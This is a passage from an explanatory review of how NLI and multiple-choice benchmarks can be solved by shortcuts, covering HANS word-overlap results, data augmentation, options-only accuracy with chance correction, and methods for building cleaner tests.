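A model that equates shared words with entailment and a model that flips a coin both score about 50 percent overall. The first scores 100 percent on the entailed half and 0 on the non-entailed half, while the second scores about 50 on each. A model that picks at random among three labels also averages 50 percent, with 33 on the entailed half and 67 on the non-entailed half, because two of its three labels count as non-entailment.

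### Results and variation between training runs

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. BERT had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MultiNLI test | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
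|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The models got almost none of the non-entailed items right, whereas a model that guessed would get about half. Their average score over the six groups doesn't show this difference, because it was between 50 and 55 percent, close to what guessing would produce. BERT got 39 percent of one kind of non-entailed item with "and" right, but none of the items in which subject and object change places.

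A model that relied on the heuristics would get these scores, but the scores don't quite prove that overlap is the cause. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, simple sentence about lawyers and bankers would get the same scores. The counts from MultiNLI make overlap the more likely explanation. Items with the same vocabulary but little overlap would have shown which explanation was right.

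The results also vary with the random choices made in training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of its final layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On HANS's non-entailed overlap items, it ranged from 5 to 55 percent, with a mean of 28 percent and a standard deviation of 12 points. Accuracy on items with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

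According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), earlier work found that the 100 models fall into two groups, one that does relatively well on the overlap items and one that fails badly. The two groups lie in separate "basins" of the loss landscape, the surface that shows how error depends on a model's weights. This suggests that the models learned two distinct solutions rather than varying randomly around one.

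A comparison of architectures based on one run each is therefore weak. On non-entailed subsequences, SPINN scored 6 percent and BERT 4, and the original paper suggested that SPINN's grammatical input might explain why it did best. But the 100 BERT runs ranged from 1 to 14 percent, so another BERT run could easily have reversed the order.

### Whether the data or the architecture is at fault

If the training data are the cause, adding examples that contradict the heuristics should help without any change to the model. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8 percent. BERT and ESIM then scored 100 percent on almost every group in HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90 percent. DA still got only 26 percent of the non-entailed overlap items right, as expected, because it has no information about word order.

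Perfect scores on familiar templates may only mean that a model has learned the templates. To test this, the researchers left some templates out of the added data and scored the models on them. BERT got every swapped subject and object right, even though it had seen no such template in training, but it failed on passive sentences. When the added data contained entailed passives but no non-entailed ones, BERT got 0 percent of the non-entailed ones right. When it contained only non-entailed passives, BERT got 0 percent of the entailed ones right, although it had scored 100 percent on these before the researchers added any data. BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from the added data, which was to use the passive form to predict the label.

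"Right for the Wrong Reasons" also tests BERT on a separate set of sentence pairs with overlapping words, which compare animals using phrases like "more nasty than". Adding HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 percent, but on long ones only from 26 to 33 percent. Most HANS sentences are short, so some of what BERT learned from the added examples may have depended on length.

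*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) gives two possible explanations for BERT's failure. BERT may lack the necessary grammatical information (the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis), or it may have the information but have seen too few examples showing that it matters for entailment (the "missed connection" hypothesis). If the second hypothesis is right, training on a few examples of one construction should improve performance on others too.

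"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" tested whether extra training examples could reduce BERT's reliance on shared words. Each example paired a hypothesis from MultiNLI with a copy whose subject and object were swapped, labeled as not entailed. One pair had the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 1,215 such pairs raised mean accuracy on non-entailed overlap items from 28 to 73 percent, and 405 pairs did almost as well. Accuracy also rose from 33 to 83 percent on a construction with relative clauses, which the added data did not include. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84 percent. Adding pairs of shuffled sentences with random labels gave no significant benefit.

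Part of this gain came from a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment", which also made BERT worse on the entailed items. Averaging the two halves shows how much better it became at telling them apart:

| HANS items | Entailed, before and after | Non-entailed, before and after | Average of both, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96 → 77 | 28 → 73 | 62 → 75 |
| Subsequence | 99 → 85 | 5 → 23 | 52 → 54 |
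| Constituent | 99 → 97 | 13 → 18 | 56 → 58 |

BERT clearly improved on overlap items. For subsequences, Min and colleagues report a moderate improvement on the non-entailed half, but a loss on the entailed half cancels most of it. Accuracy on non-entailed passives remained low, at 13 percent, and they think BERT may lack the information it needs for these items.

The experiments suggest that models adopt the heuristics mainly because of their training data. The same architectures learned to reject the heuristics when the data included examples that contradicted them, and a few hundred such examples were enough for some constructions. But an architecture also limits which rules a model can learn, as DA's results show. The spread among the 100 BERT runs is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

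### Language models from 2022 to 2024

Large language models can do the task from a written instruction, without training on MultiNLI. Much stronger models have replaced all the models tested in this part, so the results are now historical.

In 2022 Megatron-Turing NLG's developers tested the 530-billion-parameter model on HANS by putting solved examples in the prompt. With two examples, it got 70.2 percent right. Accuracy rose to 73 percent when both examples were entailed pairs, which offset the model's tendency to answer "non-entailment". With more examples and an adjusted threshold between the two answers, it reached 78.6 percent.

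The developers also published accuracy for each template type with 32 examples and a similar correction. For overlap items, these figures average 98 percent when the hypothesis is not entailed and 64 percent when it is, so the model favored the answer opposite to the heuristic's. For subsequence items, the averages are 61 percent for non-entailed items and 84 percent for entailed ones. Even after the correction, the model still favored "entailment" when the hypothesis was an unbroken copy of part of the premise.

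Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models on a collection they call Shortcut Suite. It covers six shortcuts with 3,000 items each. Three are the HANS heuristics, with items taken from HANS. For the other three, the researchers changed MultiNLI items in ways meant to leave the label the same:

- negation: they added a clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis;
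- position: they added "and red is red" or a similar phrase five times, at different places;
- style: they rewrote the premise in the style of the Bible.

Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 labeled 85.6 percent of the unchanged MultiNLI items correctly. On HANS, it got 100 percent of the non-entailed overlap items right, 73.5 percent of the non-entailed subsequences and 80.0 percent of the non-entailed constituents. Gemini-Pro got 97.7, 48.6 and 47.2 percent on the same three categories. Even in 2024, the best models rarely made errors when the second sentence rearranged words from the first, but they still made them when it copied an unbroken stretch. Gemini-Pro concluded from "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" that the professor had recommended the bankers, and its written analysis described the two sentences as syntactically identical.

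GPT-4 scored lower on the other three sets than on the unchanged items, with 54.3 percent on negation, 67.4 percent on position and 70.0 percent on style. The negation result is hard to interpret because a model that relied on "not" as a sign of contradiction would make these errors, but so would one that labelled the hypothesis neutral because the premise never mentions green or red. Counting how often the model gives each wrong label would help to separate these two explanations.

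The paper also reports that three solved MultiNLI examples in the prompt often made matters worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on non-entailed constituents fell from 40.2 to 9.3 percent. Including the entailed half changes the picture:

| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Entailed constituents (%) | Non-entailed constituents (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 96.7 | 80.0 | 88 |
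| GPT-4 | three | 94.0 | 92.0 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | none | 67.5 | 40.2 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | three | 96.7 | 9.3 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 48.8 | 75.9 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | three | 72.1 | 48.0 | 60 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo could hardly distinguish the two halves with either prompt, and the examples only made it answer "entailment" more often. A gain on one half may likewise reflect only a change in how often a model gives each answer. Asking LLaMA2-Chat-13B to reason step by step raised its accuracy on non-entailed constituents from 0.8 to 41.7 percent, but the average of the two halves stayed at 48 percent.

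Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer directly. The Llama 2 results without solved examples give little support for this, because the 70-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the 7-billion one on all three non-entailed HANS sets. The larger model had a bigger drop from its MultiNLI score mainly because that score was higher. Such drops are also hard to interpret because MultiNLI has three labels and HANS has two.

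### Errors from remembered facts and common words

Language models also use knowledge that isn't in the two sentences. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes two such biases. One is attestation bias, relying too much on what the model remembers about the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "The company bought an office in Rome" and the hypothesis is "Rome is the capital of Italy". The hypothesis is true but doesn't follow from the premise, and a model that relies on memory will wrongly answer "entailment".

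The other is relative frequency bias, in which a model relies on how common the words are. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement usually entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore often get the direction of entailment right just by checking whether the hypothesis uses the more common word. The paper reports large effects in three major families of language models, though these models too have since been superseded.

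*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of a similar problem. It defines a shortcut as a case where the evidence in the prompt favours one answer, but a different association was more common in the training text. The account explains how such errors can arise, but not how often current models make them.

HANS is unlikely to detect attestation bias, the tendency to answer "entailment" because the hypothesis matches a fact in the model's training data. Its sentences are about unnamed people, such as "the lawyer" and "the actor", so there are no such facts to match. A model can therefore pass HANS and still show this bias on sentences about real people and places. A test for the bias would pair true and false hypotheses with premises that neither entail nor contradict them, and compare how often the model answers "entailment" for each group.

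### Evidence on newer models

There appears to be no robust public result on word overlap for the leading models of 2026. HANS is still used, but mostly on older models. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT on it in 2026, and the model scored 9.5 percent on non-entailed overlap items and 52.4 percent overall, much like the original result. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used it to test a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on MultiNLI. Neither result is evidence about how current models perform when they answer from an instruction.

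Some newer work looks at overlap without a controlled test. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do better on entailment items with metaphors when the two sentences were short and similar in wording. It measured similarity by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. Longer sentences usually need more changes, so the effects of length and overlap are hard to separate. Items with similar wording may also simply be easier.

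Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, examined a related cue, the order of the parts of speech in a question. In their example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has its parts of speech in the same order.

For a controlled test, they trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on statements linking pairs such as a city and its country. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94 percent of the pairs correctly with the pattern used in training, but only 40 percent with a pattern from another area. It still got 93 percent when antonyms replaced key words in the familiar pattern, so the words' meaning mattered little. But random words of the right types, as in the Paris example, reduced accuracy to 13 percent, so that example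 is not typical of the controlled results.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, including GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick. When they replaced some words with synonyms, GPT-4o got 44 percent of entailment items right in familiar ("in-domain") patterns and 21 percent in unfamiliar ones. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy barely differed, at 84 and 81 percent. However, they counted a pattern as familiar for an item if the model had already answered that item correctly in that pattern, and as unfamiliar if it had not. Synonyms will usually not change whether an answer is correct, so some gap would appear even if the errors had nothing to do with sentence patterns. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm what data these models had trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

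### How an overlap test can mislead

HANS has 30,000 items but only 30 templates, and a model tends to get items from the same template right or wrong together. BERT's 16 percent accuracy on non-entailed overlap items is an average over five templates, on which it scored 0, 25, 18, 39 and 0 percent. The standard error is 0.5 points if we treat the 5,000 items as independent, but 7.5 points if we treat the five templates as the sample. The larger figure better reflects the uncertainty about how BERT would do on other constructions.

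Some of the sentences are also odd enough to confuse people. In "The senators paid in the office danced", most readers first take "paid" as the main verb. McCoy and colleagues had 95 online workers judge a sample of HANS, after excluding those who failed simple control questions. The workers got 76 percent right, while three linguists got 97 percent. But the workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed items (75 and 77 percent), so the sentences' difficulty does not explain why the models failed almost only on the non-entailed ones.

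The wording of a prompt and the solved examples in it can change how often a language model answers "entailment", as the GPT-3.5-Turbo results show. A low score on the non-entailed half may therefore reflect a general preference for "entailment" rather than sensitivity to word overlap, and a high score can come from a general preference for "non-entailment".

HANS and the code that generates it have been public since 2019, so any later model may have trained on its items or on new ones from the same templates. BERT scored 100 percent after such training. A high score from a current model is therefore weak evidence that it does not equate shared words with entailment. A new test with other constructions would be much more informative.

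### Writing a fresh overlap test

A minimal pair is two items that differ in as little as possible but have different right answers. The following set combines two minimal pairs with a control for overlap:

| Premise | "The doctor moved to Oslo" (high overlap) | "A physician relocated to Norway" (low overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse trained the doctor, who moved to Oslo. | entailed | entailed |
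| The nurse who trained the doctor moved to Oslo. | not entailed | not entailed |

The two premises contain exactly the same words, and each hypothesis appears once with each label, so a model cannot work out the answer from the hypothesis alone or from the number of shared words. A model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic will answer "entailment" to both high-overlap items and get one right. A model that answers "entailment" only when the premise contains the hypothesis as an unbroken string will get both wrong, because "the doctor moved to Oslo" appears unbroken only in the premise that does not entail it.

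1. Write down the heuristic to be tested and the answers it would give, and make sure that many of them are wrong.

2. Collect many different constructions, from ordinary text where possible. With 200 sets to write, 40 constructions with five wordings each are better than two constructions with 100.

3. For each wording, write two premises that reverse the label of the same hypothesis, then add a low-overlap hypothesis with the same meaning. Use invented or unnamed people, so that the model has no facts to remember. Avoid verbs such as "met", because if the buyer met the seller, the seller also met the buyer.

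4. Ask at least two people who don't know the intended labels to judge every item. Remove items on which they disagree, and report how many were removed for each construction.

5. Run simple rules on the finished test. *SEA-NLI* did this with a rule that predicts the label from Jaccard similarity, the number of words the two sentences share divided by the number of different words in both. The rule's F1 score was 57.0 percent on the unfiltered items and 39.7 on the hard set, where random guessing would give about 33. Here, such a rule should do no better than chance. Check sentence length and the hypothesis alone in the same way.

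6. Use several prompts, some with no solved examples and some with equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed ones. For a model that needs training, repeat the training. With the spread found for BERT, the average of five runs still has a standard error of about 5 points.

7. Report accuracy on each half, and the share of minimal pairs in which the model gets both items right. Always giving the same answer scores 0 on this second measure, and flipping a coin scores 25 percent.

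8. To isolate the effect of overlap, take the non-entailed items and subtract the rate of "entailment" answers on low-overlap hypotheses from the rate on high-overlap ones. If the rates are 30 and 28 percent, the model has a general problem with these sentences. If they are 30 and 5, overlap is probably misleading it. Calculate the margin of error across constructions rather than items.

9. Keep both the items and the templates private until the evaluation is over, and write new constructions for the next model. Changing existing benchmark items in the same way produces a contrast set, which can also serve to repair a benchmark.

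## Measuring what the answer options alone give away

The hypothesis-only baseline has a multiple-choice version, in which the evaluator shows a model only the answer options and asks which one is most likely to be correct. The share the model gets right is its options-only accuracy, which many papers call choices-only accuracy. If answering the items requires reading the questions, this accuracy should be no higher than chance.

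### Procedure and correction for chance

1. Remove the stem from every item and put the options in a random order.
2. Tell the model that the question is hidden, and ask for the letter of the option most likely to be correct.
3. Decide in advance how to count replies that contain no letter.
4. Compare the accuracy with chance and with the accuracy of always giving the most common letter.

The random order matters because a model that simply favours option A will beat chance on a test where A is often the key.

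Step 3 can change the result by several points. Suppose a model refuses to answer 20 of 100 four-option items and gets 40 of the other 80 right. Its score is 40 percent if refusals count as errors, 50 percent if the evaluator leaves them out, and 45 percent if each counts as a random guess. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues counted invalid replies as guesses.

The wording of the prompt affects how often a model refuses to answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues told models to use "any strategy necessary". When they switched to a standard prompt from an evaluation library, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning fell from 48 to 41 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. They think such drops came mainly from models declining to answer. A low options-only score can therefore mean that the model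 declined to guess.

Raw accuracies are not comparable between tests with different numbers of options, because a guesser gets half of all two-option items right but only a tenth of ten-option items. To correct for this, suppose that a model can identify the key on a share *s* of the items and guesses at random among the *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy *A* is then

*A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*

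and solving for *s* gives the chance-adjusted score:

*s* = (*kA* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

The score is 0 at chance and 1 when every answer is right. MMLU, a widely used test of 57 academic subjects, has four options per item, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version, has ten. A classifier that saw only the options got 39 percent of MMLU and 41 percent of MMLU-Pro right:

MMLU: (4 × 0.39 − 1) / 3 = 0.56 / 3 = 0.19

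MMLU-Pro: (10 × 0.41 − 1) / 9 = 3.1 / 9 = 0.34

The raw accuracies are only two points apart, but the options of MMLU-Pro give away almost twice as much. When the number of options *k* varies within a test, the evaluator can average 1/*k* over the items to get the chance rate *c*, and then compute (*A* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *A* is the raw accuracy.

The adjusted score can differ from the share of items that a model can solve without the question. A model that can rule out five of ten options on every item, and picks at random among the other five, gets 20 percent right and an adjusted score of 0.11. A model that can identify the key on 11 percent of the items, and picks at random on the rest, gets the same score. Repeating the test with the options in several orders helps to distinguish these cases, because a model that can identify the key will choose it every time.

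### Prompting a model with only the options

*Artifacts or Abduction* was the first study to find high options-only accuracy in language models that had seen only a few solved examples. Balepur and colleagues put 5 to 25 examples in the prompt, each with its options and the right letter but no question. Llama 2 got the highest score, 58.5 percent (0.45 after adjustment), on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. Larger models tended to do better.

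Newer models, much stronger than the four in that study, also do well without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners*, Balepur and colleagues gave twelve models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 fields, with no solved examples in the prompts. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent of ARC right, or 0.41 after adjustment. More recently, Ovcharov (2026) found in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* that GPT-5.6 still answered 52 percent of four-option items from a Ukrainian judges' exam correctly after a filter had removed the ones a weaker model could guess.

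Reasoning step by step raised accuracy more often when the models could see the question than when they saw only the answer options. Each of the twelve models answered once directly and once after reasoning, to test whether having more room to look for clues would make the problem worse. Reasoning raised options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the question visible, it raised accuracy in 27 of 36 according to the paper's introduction, but in 25 according to its results section. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only accuracy only slightly.

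### Training a classifier on the options

A prompted model may score low on the options alone because it doesn't know the habits of the people or programs that wrote them. To measure how much the options give away to a model that has learned these habits, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had its own training items, they used those. Otherwise they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half.

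| Benchmark | Options per item | Chance (%) | Options-only accuracy (%) | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50 | 83 | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | 87 | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | 93 | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 4 | 25 | 39 | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 41 | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10 | 34 | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 51 | 0.46 |

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the classifier saw neither the image nor the question.

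Given only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent when prompted and 41 percent after training. The two methods can also rank benchmarks differently by how much their options give away. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to remove its known problems. Without the question, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher. The selection apparently removed items with cues that prompted models could use, but left others with cues that a classifier can learn.

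Chandak and colleagues describe their accuracies as lower bounds on the share of items that a model could solve without the question. A better classifier might find more of these items, but raw accuracy also counts lucky guesses. A classifier would still score 10 percent by chance on a ten-option test whose options give nothing away, so the adjusted score is closer to the lower bound they describe.

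For two-option items, the adjusted score of the best possible classifier equals the total variation distance between the distribution of option pairs that list the key first and the distribution of those that list it second. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Apart from sampling error, the distance for TruthfulQA v2 is therefore at least 0.66.

A weak classifier can miss cues, as in hypothesis-only tests. DeBERTa, an older model with about 500 million parameters, did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, it failed to learn even the training items.

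A prompted model can score higher from the options alone than a trained classifier. In *Test-Time Reasoners*, GPT-5 Mini got 49 percent of MMLU right from the options after reasoning, ten points more than the trained Qwen3-4B. With 1,000 items, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The small classifier can learn how the wrong options differ in style from the correct ones, but a larger model has more subject knowledge. It makes sense to report scores from both.

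Training also requires a large benchmark. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, has only 198 items. Splitting it in half would leave 99 for scoring, and the margin of error around chance would be about 8.5 points.

### How options reveal the key

A model can sometimes find the correct option by picking the one that differs from the others. Chandak and colleagues report that Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 how well this worked on the original TruthfulQA, which had four options per question. This prompted a second version with only one wrong option per question. Neither of two options can be the odd one out, but the trained classifier still got 83 percent right, so the correct and wrong options must also differ in other ways.

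MMLU-Pro contains similar items. One asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine of its options are numbers in J/K, while the correct answer is "0" with no unit. In another, about what bacterial cells lack, the correct answer is a much longer list than any of the wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues found these cues by reading items that the classifier had answered correctly. A model could use these cues, but finding them this way doesn't show that the classifier used them.

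Other distractors are implausible. An item in SciQ, a set of science questions, asks which type of tree is dominant in temperate forests and offers "fungus", "vines", "deciduous" and "shrubs". Only "deciduous" describes a kind of tree, so someone who guesses that the question is about trees can pick it without knowing anything about forests. Crowd workers without expertise in the subject wrote many of SciQ's distractors, sometimes choosing from a program's suggestions.

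Using a language model to write distractors may create further cues. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues suggest in *Artifacts or Abduction* that this may explain why HellaSwag had the highest options-only accuracy. MMLU-Pro took its extra distractors from GPT-4 Turbo. Chandak and colleagues tested a replica of MMLU in which a language model had written both the questions and the options, and their classifier scored 61 percent on it, compared with 39 percent on MMLU. These comparisons all suggest that model-written distractors add cues, but none of them changes only the author of the distractors. MMLU-Pro also has more options than MMLU, and the replica has different questions. A controlled comparison would keep the same stems, keys and number of options.

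The key also tends to be about a more common topic than the distractors. Among Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, for example, people write most about Paris. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured this by retrieving Wikipedia passages similar to the combined options, without the question, and assigning each passage to the option it most resembled. Always choosing the option with the most passages gave scores up to 9.0 percent above random guessing. Two of their three question sets were private university exams, so experienced question writers leave this cue too. Distractors written by language models were often about as prevalent as those written by experts, so this cue probably doesn't explain why model-written options seem to give away more.

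Some cues are in a single option, such as the word "always", while others appear only when a model compares the options. To separate them, Balepur and colleagues showed models one option at a time in *Artifacts or Abduction* and asked whether it was correct. They converted these answers into a score for each four-option item:

- 0.25 if the model rejected every option, since it would have to guess;
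- 0 if it accepted at least one option but rejected the key;
- 1/*m* if it accepted *m* options including the key.

If a model accepts the key and one distractor, for example, it scores 0.5. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all the options together, so they were comparing options as well as using cues in single ones. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with one option at a time. Its longer options may contain more cues, but the researchers also suspect that these models had trouble with long prompts.

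Options that have no content of their own avoid these problems. Ovcharov tested two models on a Swiss law exam where every option only refers to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". Without the question, both models scored no better than chance.

### Whether success without the question is a fault

Chandak and colleagues argue that any above-chance accuracy from the answer options alone casts doubt on what a benchmark measures, because the model hasn't seen the question. Balepur and colleagues disagree in *Test-Time Reasoners*. They compare the model to a student who doesn't know the answer but knows enough to rule out some options, and they think the model may likewise be using the skills the item was meant to test.

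Their evidence comes from 180 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3, which had answered ARC items from the options alone. One researcher sorted the contents into five strategies, and a second labelled 20 of the traces independently and agreed 93 percent of the time. The strategies were:

- recalling a fact that supports an option;
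- eliminating options that are false in themselves, such as one in which rabbits eat mice;
- noticing a property that several options share, for example that three are non-renewable resources;
- guessing the hidden question and answering it;
- following a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number.

The traces contained some shallow cues, but the other strategies were more common. The researchers also checked whether the guessed questions had the same meaning as the real ones. On ARC, the meanings matched in 83 percent of the cases where the model then chose the correct answer, and in 9 percent of the cases where it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent. These percentages cover only the traces in which the model guessed a question, so they don't show what share of all correct answers came from guessing it.

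The large difference suggests that guessing the right question helps a model find the key, but choosing the key could also help it guess the question. A model that has already chosen the car engine because it is the only option not found in a kitchen can easily write a question with that answer. That question is more likely to match the original if the engine is the key. Asking for the question before the choice would reduce this problem, though the model might already favour one option when it writes the question.

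*Artifacts or Abduction* had tested this two-step approach, in which a model first writes a question for the options and then answers it. The models did about as well this way as when they answered directly, but the answers from the two methods agreed only moderately. For Llama 2 on ARC, Balepur and colleagues examined 43 successful cases in which one of the options answered the invented question. Only 42 percent of these questions matched the original, so reconstructing the question could explain some of the successes but not all.

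A statistical analysis in *Test-Time Reasoners* also gives only limited support. On ARC, the odds of success were about half as high when a trace contained a shallow cue. None of the other four strategies was significantly associated with success or failure, and on MMLU neither were shallow cues. So although the traces contain many recalled facts and guessed questions, these often appear alongside wrong answers too.

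It is also uncertain how well the traces reflect what determined the answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks:

1. They compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. The answers stayed the same far more often than chance would predict.
2. They asked GPT-5 to predict the chosen option from the trace. It was right more than 90 percent of the time.
3. They altered 42 items, for instance by duplicating the key or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

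These checks make it unlikely that the traces are irrelevant, but a trace can support an answer without having produced it. The model may have responded to small differences in wording that the trace doesn't mention. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence". They also can't rule out that the models saw the items in training, although no guessed question was identical to the original.

Chandak and colleagues have the stronger argument when the goal is to judge an item. If a model can find the correct answer from the options alone, a right answer doesn't show that it understood the question. Reconstructing a missing question takes skill, but not the skill a physics item is supposed to measure. The exception is an item whose stem adds nothing, such as "Which of the following options is correct?", because judging the options on their own is then the intended task.

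Balepur and colleagues rightly argue that a model's success with only the answer options is weak evidence that it relies on shortcuts, because a model that recognises a false statement without seeing the question has shown some relevant knowledge.

*BenchMarker* applies this distinction. Balepur and colleagues had three models choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question, while another model judged whether the guess matched the original. In their example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The audit treats only the first route as a serious fault. But the same item allows both routes, so when a strong model infers the question, the audit may miss a cue that a weaker model would use. The options of items that pass should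 therefore still be checked.

### Whether models use these cues when they can read the question

Options-only success, like hypothesis-only success, doesn't show whether a model uses the same cues when it also sees the question, so subtracting options-only accuracy from ordinary accuracy doesn't measure its reliance on them. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this reliance with pairs of questions that have the same two options but different correct answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. A model that considers only the options gives the same answer to both questions and gets exactly one right.

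They built the pairs from six existing commonsense datasets, without writing any new questions:

1. Treat every item as a point in a network.
2. Connect two items if the key of each means nearly the same as a distractor of the other. This makes it likely that both keys are plausible answers to both questions.
3. Choose the largest possible set of connections in which no item appears twice.
4. For each connected pair, keep both questions and offer only the two keys as options.

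This produced 820 questions. Twelve models ranked almost the same on them as on the original 7,611, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 when the prompt included five solved examples and 0.91 when it included ten. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in the opposite order. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so about four pairs switched order with five examples and about three with ten. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to cues in the options.

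That conclusion is reasonable for the ranking, but it doesn't show that the models didn't use the cues. If all twelve relied on them to a similar degree, their accuracy would fall by similar amounts on the new questions and the ranking would stay the same. Comparing accuracy between the two tests doesn't resolve this, because the new questions have only two options and the originals had up to eight. The share of pairs with both answers right would be more informative. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

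The scoring method can increase the influence of the options. In one common method, the evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each option after the question and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. Cho, So and Lee (2026) found in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* that this method is vulnerable to superficial features of the options, even when the score is adjusted for their length. They use the term "choice sensitivity" for the degree to which the options rather than the question determine a model's predictions.

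Their alternative, the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ), is meant to isolate the effect of the question. Suppose a question asks for an African capital, and a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20 without the question and 0.25 with it, while "Antananarivo" rises from 0.001 to 0.10. The ordinary method picks Paris because its final probability is higher. A score based on the change picks Antananarivo because the question raised its probability much more. Cho and colleagues report that NPSQ remained stable when they modified the options. NPSQ needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

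There is some evidence that the answer options help models that reason before answering, even when the question is visible. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the options, and found that reasoning models were especially good at using them. But using the options includes working backwards from one and eliminating unlikely ones, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from flaws in the test items.

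In *Test-Time Reasoners*, Balepur and colleagues again found recalled facts and eliminated options in traces from models that could see the question as well as the options. The traces also contained shallow cues, but usually after the model had solved the problem, as a check on whether the answer looked plausible. This suggests that the cues mattered less than they did without the question, though the same reservations about traces apply.

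An auditor can test a current model more directly by keeping the options and changing the stem. The item about exothermic reactions could become "Which of these is designed to keep food cold?", which makes the refrigerator the key. A model that follows the kitchen cue will still choose the car engine. A model that gets 60 of 200 such items wrong would choose the old key about 20 times if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. If it chooses the old key 45 times, the old cue is a likely cause. The old key might also be a tempting answer to the new question, so the auditor should make the same change to items that models could not solve from the options alone and compare how often the model chooses the old key in each set.

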